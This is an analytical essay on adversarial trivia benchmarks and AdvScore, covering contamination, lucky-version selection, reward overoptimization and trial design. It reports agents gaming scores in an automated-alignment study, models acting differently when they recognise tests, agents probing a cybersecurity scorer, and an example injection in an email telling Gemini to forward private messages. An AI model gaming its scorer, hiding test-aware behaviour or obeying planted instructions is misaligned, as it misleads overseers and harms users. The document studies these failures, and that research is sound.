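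When one model played both roles, its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the official answers were correct. Seirênes also uses one model for both roles, but takes its answers from an existing key. The difference suggests that having such a key matters more than keeping the two roles in separate models, although the systems differ in many other ways.

*R-Zero*'s successors bring in more outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger human-written examples to imitate, and its filter selects medium-difficulty questions from human and synthetic sources. The human examples may keep questions closer to ones people would ask, but the filter still measures difficulty by the Solver's success rather than by people's. *Dr. Zero* (2026) has no human-written training questions but connects the question writer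 and solver to a search system.

### Filtering the questions or improving the reward

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether self-play collapses because of a bad reward or because of bad questions. One model wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. It earned more for writing programs that it then failed to predict. The researchers varied two things independently:

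- A filter either admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, or admitted everything in a readable format.
- The reward for a prediction depended either on the program's true output or on how many of the model's other predictions agreed with it.

The untrained model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. Training with the filter raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward measured only agreement, while training without it lowered accuracy to below 1% under every reward tested. Scores on two tests from outside the loop, predicting a program's input and writing code, also rose with the filter and fell without it.

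Without the filter, the agreement reward failed because the model could earn it by giving the same wrong answer every time. The true-output reward failed because some programs had outputs that changed from run to run or depended on how the computer displayed a number, so even a perfect understanding of the program didn't guarantee the official answer. A second experiment used a tiny programming language in which every program has exactly one possible output. In that language, the true-output reward prevented collapse even without the filter, but the agreement reward did not.

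Small leaks also mattered. When both roles relied on the model's own answers and the filter let in 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the model's agreement with itself and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 during training, while validation scores still looked normal. When the filter let in 40%, accuracy on output prediction collapsed, but an average over several tests stayed near its starting level.

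A program can't check questions about culture or language by running them, so human answers would have to serve as the filter. Pu and colleagues' results support the earlier suggestion to first keep the questions that most skilled people answer correctly, and only then select for difficulty. But they studied programs that could be checked mechanically, and human judgement would be slower and less consistent.

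### Training Gemini against hidden instructions

Developers also use automated attacks to make models safer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on attacks hidden in data. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarize their unread emails, and one contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The model should treat that instruction as text to summarize, but it may follow the instruction instead.

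Google's software searches for such attacks by trying candidate instructions on a collection of invented private information and conversations, looking for wording that succeeds across many of them. It then tests that wording on cases not used in the search. Google used what it learned from attacking Gemini 2.0 to improve Gemini 2.5, partly by training it on adversarial examples.

Shi and colleagues conclude that automated adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks, as long as the developers make a concerted effort. Such losses are therefore apparently avoidable in at least some settings, although Kaushik and colleagues had found a large loss on other question-answering datasets after training on questions that fooled a model. Shi and colleagues add that the training mainly improves resistance to known attacks, and that nobody can list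 every possible attack. They recommend adding protections around the model instead of relying on training alone.

Tests need to include new attacks because many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed when those attacks changed slightly. Google therefore lets the attacking software adapt to each defence before measuring how well the defence works. This is a much better test than repeating old attacks, but Google also uses the same programme of attacks to guide improvements to Gemini, so a separate team with different methods would provide a more independent test.

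They also found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because these models also followed the attacker's instructions better. AdvScore could not represent a test on which greater ability makes failure more likely, because its γ is always positive.

Google kept the attacks realistic by focusing on actions that could do real harm, such as leaking private data, and on attacks that would work on many users. It didn't compare Gemini with people. A useful comparison would measure how often a competent human assistant reading the same emails would obey the hidden instruction. Most people would probably notice a crude instruction, but a convincing one might fool them too.

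### Agents that search for the fix

An automated system can search for better ways to train instead of harder cases. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley published in August, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 for this search. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, invented facts, social bias and obeying hidden instructions.

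Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and tested the model on three to five safety benchmarks. It then tried to improve the method, and could build on the other agents' results. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on any benchmark's questions.

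For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which favors balanced progress. For example, closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 0.5, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other scores only 0.3. A method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark on which it made no improvement.

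The researchers then tested the methods in several ways that the agents had not been able to optimise for.

| Test | Role in the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Agents saw the scores but not the questions | Scores improved for all ten failures |
| One hidden benchmark per failure | Agents never saw it | The top method beat the original model for all ten |
| Petri, a simulated conversation with a model under pressure | None | Better on almost every failure and conversation length |
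| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | None | The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted |

The result on the hidden benchmarks is fair because the researchers evaluated the method that ranked first on the visible ones. If the training had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 studies. For the last two tests, they chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because that benchmark had helped select the method, they used Petri only as the final test.

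When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is probably the study's most useful result for the AdvScore proposal, because a set of high-scoring questions can also cover only a few weaknesses.

In another experiment, 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. The agents were trying to improve the Petri scores, so those scores are not an independent test here, although they were for the smaller models.

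Any loss in ordinary performance was limited, but the study can't rule out a small one. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method only if its whole 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell below the original model's. A method that caused a modest drop could therefore pass if the intervals still overlapped. Monitoring software found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work, and the researchers excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate a benchmark.

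In the study, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours proposing training methods. Unlike the people in AdvScore, they didn't provide a standard for the benchmark questions. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on. Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

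The agents also had an unusually clear target, because researchers had already built benchmarks for each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks that people find hard to judge. On such tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

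## What goes wrong when the same evaluation trains and tests a model?

When the automated researchers optimised for only one safety benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The wording is from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular chatbot ranking.

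Suppose a developer trains a model with the help of AdvQA's 182 questions and then tests it on the same questions, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. The model may have become better at answering questions in general. But there are four other possible reasons for the rise:

- The model memorised some of the questions.
- It learned the habits of the five people who wrote them.
- The developer trained many versions and kept the one that happened to score best.
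- The model learned to recognise the test, or to exploit the way it is marked.

These problems need different defences, and a defence against one often does nothing about the others.

### Memorising the questions

A model that fails 91 of the 182 questions could raise its score from 50% to 70% by memorising the answers to just 36 of the questions it failed. Its accuracy on new questions would stay at 50%.

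This can happen by accident, because AdvQA is public and its questions can end up in the text that companies collect from the web for training. Careful developers check for such overlap. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

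Searching for identical text misses paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews earlier work, adds that datasets derived from a benchmark can cause contamination even if they contain no exact copies. Contamination is even harder to detect in trivia. The training question "Which Georgian king established the city now called Tbilisi?" would teach a model the answer to "Who founded Tbilisi?", though the two questions share only the word "Tbilisi".

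The simplest defence is to write fresh questions after training. The model can't have memorised their wording, although it may still have learned the same facts from other questions. The questions stay fresh only until someone publishes them or uses them in training. AdvScore also needs new human answers for every new batch, so this defence is more expensive than it would be for an ordinary benchmark.

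Keeping a test set private makes it last longer, but it protects the answer key better than the questions, because a company that runs its own model receives every question an evaluator sends to it. Singh and colleagues make this point about Chatbot Arena, a ranking where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Developers who connect their own models to the site can collect all the prompts those models receive.

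### Learning the writers' habits

New questions from the same writers can still be predictable in other ways. Sung and colleagues labelled each AdvQA question with the tactic that made it hard for models. The model has to combine several familiar clues in 57 questions and reason through several steps in 50 more, which together make up 59% of the dataset. Another 24 contain information that isn't needed for the answer.

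A model trained on AdvQA could learn to expect these tactics. Some of this would be useful elsewhere, since people outside trivia also ask multi-step questions. But the model could also learn which details these five writers tend to add as distractions, which would help very little with anyone else's questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much practice at a type of test can affect scores. They compared 56 language models on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

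They then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The newer models had apparently done better mainly because they had already been trained on this kind of task.

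Another experiment makes it less likely that the newer models' advantage came from memorising test questions. The standard procedure for two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this procedure. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. The questions hadn't changed, so memorising them can't easily explain why only one format favoured the newer models.

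Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this kind of practice cheating, and they recommend giving all models equal practice before comparing them. This removes the advantage of models that had already practiced, but it doesn't show whether the practice is useful for anything besides the test.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with data from Chatbot Arena. They kept the training budget fixed and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Whether this is a problem depends on what the model is for, because Arena prompts come from real people and learning to answer them well may please similar users.

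Testing on examples from new writers is the natural way to guard against this kind of learning. On ANLI, most of the gain from adversarial training carried over to writers who had contributed no training data. But AdvQA's writers all came from the trivia community, and new writers from that community would probably share many of their conventions. If they used the same interface, they would also be writing questions to fool the same small models. A stronger test would use writers with a different background and different tools.

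### Choosing the best of many versions

A score can be too high even if the model learned nothing from the test, because keeping the best-scoring of many versions favours those that scored well by luck. With 182 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of each version's score is 3.7 percentage points.

Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the errors in their measured scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will look about 7 points better than it is (1.87 × 3.7).

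Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the problem. If the test happens to contain unusually easy questions, all the scores rise together, so no version stands out. When the correlation between any two versions' scores is ρ, the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Versions tried | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
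| 20 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 9.3 points | 6.6 points | 2.9 points |

Choosing by AdvScore can make the inflation worse because it weights each question by its discrimination (γ), so a few questions can dominate. If half of AdvQA's questions had a γ of 3 and the other half a γ of 0.5, the weighted accuracy would be about as noisy as an unweighted accuracy on 120 questions, and the standard error would rise from 3.7 to 4.6 points.

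Chatbot Arena has had this problem. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4, and that the site's rules let companies publish only their best result. To see how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margins of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without having a better model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

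(Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the simulated benefit of private testing, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, so the live experiment is better evidence.)

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how much correlated errors reduce the effect of selecting the best version. Across the correlations they considered, picking the best of 27 related versions required the same statistical correction as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

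Yang and Chen also show that it is easy to overestimate the correlation. In one family of five models, the versions' results on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard in the study ranks models by an average that weights every benchmark equally, and for an average of two benchmarks the correlation was only 0.46. It was lower because the versions agreed less on one of the two, GSM8K, which had far fewer questions and so supplied about 91% of the noise. The correlation also depends on what counts as chance, and it rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions.

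On the same leaderboard, Yang and Chen examined 394 gaps between models ranked next to each other. They found that 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tried any hidden versions, so selection isn't always the main problem.

### Why repeated testing has often done little harm

ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image classification benchmarks, remained useful for comparing models after years of reuse, although these numbers might lead us to expect otherwise. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks in the same way as the old ones. Accuracy dropped on the new tests, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If the newer models had mostly been exploiting quirks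 of the old test, their gains should have shrunk on the new one.

An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found no sign that tuning models on the test set led to overfitting.

Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a second check. While a competition is running, participants can submit many times and see their results on one part of the test data. A separate part, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared results on the two parts in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

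At least two things may limit the damage from reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the correlation between models. Blum and Hardt argued that people do less damage if they only check whether a model beats the previous best.

The size of the test also matters. On CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the best of 20 independent, equally good versions with 95% accuracy would score only 0.4 points above its true accuracy. On AdvQA, which has 182 questions, the gap would be 7 points at 50% accuracy. The re-tests are therefore good evidence that developers can reuse a large test many times, but weak evidence about a test as small as AdvQA. The re-tested image classifiers and other models also had not been trained on the test data, so the results can't rule out problems from memorisation.

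### Limiting what developers learn from each test

Two methods from 2015 let developers reuse a test while reducing how much they can fit their models to it. One is the reusable holdout by Dwork and colleagues. It works by comparing a result on the training data with the same result on the hidden test data:

1. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training result.
2. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the hidden result with some random noise added.
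3. The hidden data has a budget for such disagreements, and when it runs out, the developer needs new data.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model has 72% accuracy in training and 71% on the hidden questions, the developer receives the answer "72%" and learns only that the two roughly agree. If the accuracies are 80% and 71%, the developer receives an answer near 71%, which is a sign of overfitting. The threshold is slightly random, so nobody can work out the hidden result by probing around it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* notes that, in the worst case, this method supports quadratically more queries than ordinary reuse of a test.

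The other method, Blum and Hardt's Ladder, is meant for leaderboards. A submission gets a new score only if it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best. With a step of 5 points and a best score of 60%, submissions that scored 58%, 61% and 63% would all be listed at 60%. One that scored 66% would be listed at 65%, since the Ladder rounds to the nearest step. With 5-point steps, the best score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many models people submit, so the leaderboard reveals very little about the hidden questions.

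Both methods work poorly on small tests. With 182 questions, the thresholds and steps have to be several points wide to exceed the noise, so a developer would miss a real improvement of 3 points. The Ladder can also report a lucky result as an improvement. If the previous best is 50% and the luckiest of 20 equally good versions scores 57%, the leaderboard will show 55%. Limiting the feedback also doesn't help if the questions have leaked into the training data.

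The simpler defence, as with checkpoints, is to test the chosen version once on different questions. This doesn't improve the choice, since the developer may still have picked an average version that scored well by chance.

### When training exploits the scorer

The scores so far have come from a reliable answer key, but if the marking has weaknesses, training can reinforce responses that exploit them. If the software marks any response correct that contains the words in the key, a model could answer "Atlanta or Tbilisi" to the question about the capital of Georgia and be marked correct whichever Georgia the writer meant. Stricter marking would fix this example, but some weaknesses are harder to see in advance.

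The problem is greater when the scorer is a model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to produce answers that get high scores because of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The smaller model's score kept improving, while the gold score rose and then fell.

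When they optimised by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score roughly followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. Specifically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score is highest at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and all of the gain is gone by d = 10. A developer who looked only at the smaller model's score would see no reason to stop.

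Later researchers tried to prevent this by using several reward models and accepting only answers that all of them scored highly. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that this reduced the problem considerably. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that some of the problem remained, because reward models trained on similar data make some of the same mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

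For AdvScore, the risk is greatest if software predicts the human answers, because a question writer could learn to exploit the software's mistakes. Regularly giving people a random sample of the questions would reveal this. If the predicted human advantage keeps growing while the real one shrinks, the developers should stop training.

### Recognising the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that, in the same research, inserting or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions.

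The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. When other researchers artificially strengthened or weakened models' awareness of a test, the size and direction of the effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

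Whether a model recognises a test is also hard to measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but warns that this is only a lower limit, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) partly supports that warning. Some internal layers distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six open-weight models it covers, though this doesn't show that the models acted on the distinction.

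Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem for trivia than for tests of honesty or safety. A model that suspects a test can refrain from a harmful action, but its suspicion won't help it recall a fact it never learned. It could still recognise the style of an adversarial question and avoid the most obvious answer. That would raise its score on AdvQA and might lead to mistakes on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

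Models that can act on a computer have more ways to exploit an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the misconduct of OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked.

One defence is to keep some evaluations out of training altogether. The study of automated researchers used its simulated conversations only as a final test of the smaller models. For a model trained with AdvScore, the separate evaluation could be a different kind of task, marked by people who had no part in the training. This would reveal many gains that exist only on the original test. But if the developers use the result to decide what to train next, the evaluation influences training even though the model never saw the questions. A model that recognises tests in general may also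 recognise this one.

### Why a falling AdvScore is ambiguous

Training that makes a model better at a dataset's questions lowers the dataset's AdvScore, because it narrows the margin between humans and models. Sung and colleagues present such declines as a measure of how well models withstand adversarial questions over time. They acknowledge that it may be hard to identify exactly why models improved. Identifying the cause is much harder if the questions were used in training.

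Suppose every question in a dataset is like the one that scored 0.83 in the worked example. If a model that represents the skilled models raises its success rate on these questions from 27% to 73%, it matches the skilled humans, and every question's score drops to zero. This happens whether the model learned to reason better or memorised 46% of the dataset's answers, because the fit uses only the record of right and wrong answers.

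The score can also fall when no model has changed, for example because the organisers recruit beginners. Suppose four people with skills of −1, 0, 1 and 2 have answered the questions. Their average is 0.5, so only the last two count as skilled, and the average skill of those two is 1.5. The organisers then add four beginners with a skill of −2. The overall average falls to −0.75, so the person with a skill of 0 also counts as skilled, and the skilled group's average falls to 1. If the skilled models have a skill of 0.8 and the question parameters stay the same, the human lead shrinks by almost two thirds, from 0.24 to 0.09.

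Changing which models the study includes can do the same. In the earlier example, dropping the two weakest models removed the whole human lead.

Fixing both groups before training starts prevents this, as long as the trained model is scored separately against the same people. But it can't make the original choice of people representative, and it leaves the other explanations for a falling score open. Further tests can narrow those down, since the explanations predict different results:

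| Why the score fell | New questions, same writers | New questions, different writers |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answers | No improvement | No improvement |
| The developer picked a lucky version | No improvement | No improvement |
| The model learned the writers' habits | Improvement | Little or none |
| The model became better at this kind of question | Improvement | Improvement |

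Real cases will often mix these. The first two rows look the same, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a search for overlap with the training data and a record of how many versions the developer tried. An improvement in both columns is still limited to trivia, and both sets have to be large enough to detect the improvement. With 182 questions in each of two independent tests, the difference between two accuracies near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points.

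The published declines from 2020 to 2024 are ambiguous in the same way, because the newer models may have seen some of the questions in training. Testing both the old and new models on new questions in the style of TrickMe would give a better idea of how much of TrickMe's decline came from better models.

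## What experiment would show that the score improves adaptability?

If a model improves after training on questions with high AdvScores, the improvement may come from selecting questions by score or from using questions that people wrote to fool a model. The proposed trial below is meant to separate these two causes, and nobody has run it. Its random assignment of writers comes from Kaushik and colleagues, and its independently written test comes from Wallace and colleagues.

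### Five training sets

One group of writers produces a pool of 12,000 questions while trying to fool a model. Ten people and a panel of models then answer every question in the pool. A second group, chosen at random from the same writers, covers the same subjects without a model in the loop. Five copies of one starting model each train on 3,000 of these questions:

1. ordinary questions, chosen at random from the second group's work
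2. questions from the pool that fooled the model in the loop
3. the pool's questions with the largest raw gap between human and model success rates
4. the pool's questions with the highest AdvScores
5. the pool's questions with the highest scores after software has shuffled the AdvScores among them at random

The comparison between the last two sets matters most. The shuffled set is a random sample of the pool, so it comes from the same writers, who had the same instructions and tried to fool the same model. If the AdvScore set produces a better model than the shuffled set does, the scores must contain useful information. Comparing the AdvScore set with the raw-gap set then tests whether IRT adds anything to a simple subtraction.

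A sixth set could use scores fitted to the models' answers alone, with an assumed value for human skill. Within one dataset, AdvScore ranks questions only by their difficulty and discrimination, and the models' answers might be enough to estimate both. If this set worked equally well, collecting human answers would be unnecessary.

The starting model has to be less skilled than the skilled humans, or every AdvScore will be negative. Each copy should also train on the same set of ordinary questions, since training on adversarial data alone has often made models worse on other data. Each copy should get the same number of tuning attempts.

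With ten human answers per question, the scores will be noisy. The organisers can measure this noise by computing every score twice, once from each half of the people and the models' attempts. If the two versions rank the questions very differently, a disappointing result would be weak evidence against the idea, because the trial would barely have tested it.

### Equal numbers and equal cost

The AdvScore set costs far more than an ordinary set of the same size, because people have to answer all 12,000 candidates to find the best 3,000. Suppose an adversarial question costs $1.00 to write and check and an ordinary one costs $0.50, as with ANLI and SNLI. Ten human answers add about $0.83 per candidate at the rate that Sung and colleagues paid crowdworkers. The 12,000 candidates then cost about $22,000, or $7.32 for each question in the AdvScore set.

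The trial therefore needs two rounds of training, one with equal numbers of questions and one with equal spending. The table assumes that 40% of adversarial questions fool the model.

| Training set | Questions at equal numbers | Questions at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 44,000 |
| Fooled a model | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Largest raw gap | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Highest AdvScore | 3,000 | 3,000 |
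| Shuffled AdvScore | 3,000 | 22,000 |

Comparing sets with equal numbers of questions tests whether the score identifies better questions. To find out whether a developer should pay for the score, the sets must instead cost the same. The shuffled set is then almost 15 times larger, because choosing questions at random requires no human answers, so it is much harder for the AdvScore set to beat.

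All this training data would cost about $54,000, slightly more than Kaushik and colleagues spent on their whole study. Skilled answerers would probably charge more than crowdworkers.

### Four tests of the trained models

The tests below run from the weakest evidence of adaptability to the strongest.

1. New adversarial questions come from writers who contributed nothing to the training data. They write against a model from outside the trial, so that none of the five trained models is at a special disadvantage. Success here could still mean that the model has learned how adversarial questions usually work.
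2. Ordinary questions come from writers who have no model to fool. This test mainly checks whether adversarial training has done any damage.
3. Questions from new domains cover subjects that are absent from the training data, such as bus timetables or tenancy law. The organisers draw these subjects at random from a long list before training starts.
4. A real task might be answering the enquiries that people send to a public library. Librarians who don't know which model wrote an answer judge whether it solved the enquirer's problem.

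Tests like the last one are rare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. It also found that 27% relied at least partly on whatever data was easily available, which is why the new domains are drawn at random. The paper recommends defining the ability precisely and measuring its parts separately. For adaptability, this means publishing four results instead of one average.

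Each test needs a human baseline, which only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review had. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 83%. If people score 85%, the model has closed 60% of its gap with people, but if they score 99%, it has closed only 16%. The baseline should come from people whose answers weren't used to calculate the AdvScores. On the real task, it should come from people who do that job.

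The organisers should also check how difficult the test questions are. Sun and colleagues proved that if a test has no questions in some range of difficulty, and a model's improvement could lie entirely within that range, then collecting more answers to the same questions cannot guarantee that the chance of detecting the improvement will exceed the chance of reporting one when there is none. A pilot with models of varied ability would reveal such gaps in time to fill them.

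### How many test questions?

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 83%, and each answers its own random set of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. That is about 2,600 questions per model. With 182 questions each, as in AdvQA, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points.

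Giving both models the same questions helps because the luck of the draw affects them equally. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't change the difference between their scores. Only the questions on which their results differ count. If these make up a share d of the test, the number of questions needed falls to roughly

n = 7.85 · d/(p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of questions with different results (d) | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Smallest difference 182 questions can detect |
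|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,740 | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 870 | 6.6 points |
| 5% | 440 | 4.6 points |

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, d would be about 30% and testing both on the same questions would save nothing. Copies of one model with similar training should differ much less. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests in twelve languages, the top five fine-tuned systems differed on an average of 3.6% of the questions.

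The formula seems to work on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used it to choose how many questions to use when comparing three pairs of models. In repeated samples of those sizes, the standard statistical test found the difference 80% to 83% of the time, against a target of 80%. Across 40 comparisons, giving both models the same questions typically cut the number needed by about half.

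Asking each question several times also helps when a model's answers vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with 198 shared questions, where collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Because of an arithmetic slip, Miller uses a variance of 1/9 where his assumptions imply 1/12, so the differences should be 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same slip affects his recommendation of about 1,000 questions for detecting a 3-point difference, which should be about 730.) However, repeated answers can't compensate for an unrepresentative set of questions.

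### Luck in training, writers and subjects

These calculations compare two trained models, but the claim is about a training method, and two runs on the same data can produce different models. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT ten times on questions that had fooled it, its accuracy on ordinary questions had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, compared with 0.5 points for ordinary training data.

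Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 1 point in the new trial, and d, the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, is 10%. With 870 questions and one training run per set, the variation between runs lowers the chance of detecting a 3-point difference from 80% to about 39%. Ten runs per set and about 1,060 questions would bring it back to 80%. The organisers should reshuffle the scores for every run so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky shuffle.

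Ten training runs are practical for a small model but not for a very large one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run when repeated training takes too much compute. This is a reasonable fallback, but it can't show how different the model would have been with another random start.

Rerunning the training doesn't reveal whether the test questions themselves were an unlucky draw, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. This kind of luck is a bigger problem when questions come in groups, because questions by one writer or on one subject tend to favour the same model. The number needed then grows by a factor of

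1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation, within a group, of the difference between the two models' results. In a leaderboard comparison that Kotawala examined, detecting a gap of 6.6 points would have taken 432 independent questions. After he allowed for differences between the 14 subjects, it took 13,621.

The remedy is to use many small groups. If r is 0.02 and each group has 25 questions, the factor is 1.48, so about 1,560 questions are needed instead of 1,060. The new-domain test could therefore have 1,600 questions on 64 subjects, with a different writer for each subject. If five writers produced all 1,600, the test would be only as informative as about 220 independent questions. The other tests need similar numbers of writers, and the real task needs enquiries from many people.

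A real task could also involve rare but serious mistakes, which take even more cases to study. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that showing a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model if each model answers a different set. So the library trial should use the share of solved enquiries as its main result and treat dangerous answers as a warning sign.

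All these estimates depend on guesses about d, r and the variation between runs. A pilot would provide better values, and the organisers could then simulate the whole trial thousands of times. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used such simulations for machine translation and found that a typical test of about 2,000 examples had a 75% chance of detecting a one-point improvement on a standard quality measure.

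### A separate trial for the writing stage

The claim about benchmark construction needs its own experiment, in which organisers randomly assign writers to one of three displays:

- The first group sees live AdvScores, with a range of uncertainty, for recent batches of questions.
- The second group sees only whether each question fooled a model.
- The third group sees neither.

The question writers in all three groups get the same time, instructions and pay for each valid question. A prize for high scores, like the one in the AdvQA competition, would mix the effect of seeing the scores with the effect of the money. People and models answer the questions from all three groups, but only the first group sees the scores.

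One of the trial's three outcomes is validity, the share of submitted questions that expert reviewers accept as clear and correctly answered. The reviewers must not know which display the writer saw.

The second outcome is diversity, because a group could do well on the other two by exploiting one weakness hundreds of times. Reviewers can label each question's subject and the tactic that makes it hard, and software can measure how similar the questions' wording is. The comparison should use equal numbers of questions from each group, since larger sets tend to cover more subjects.

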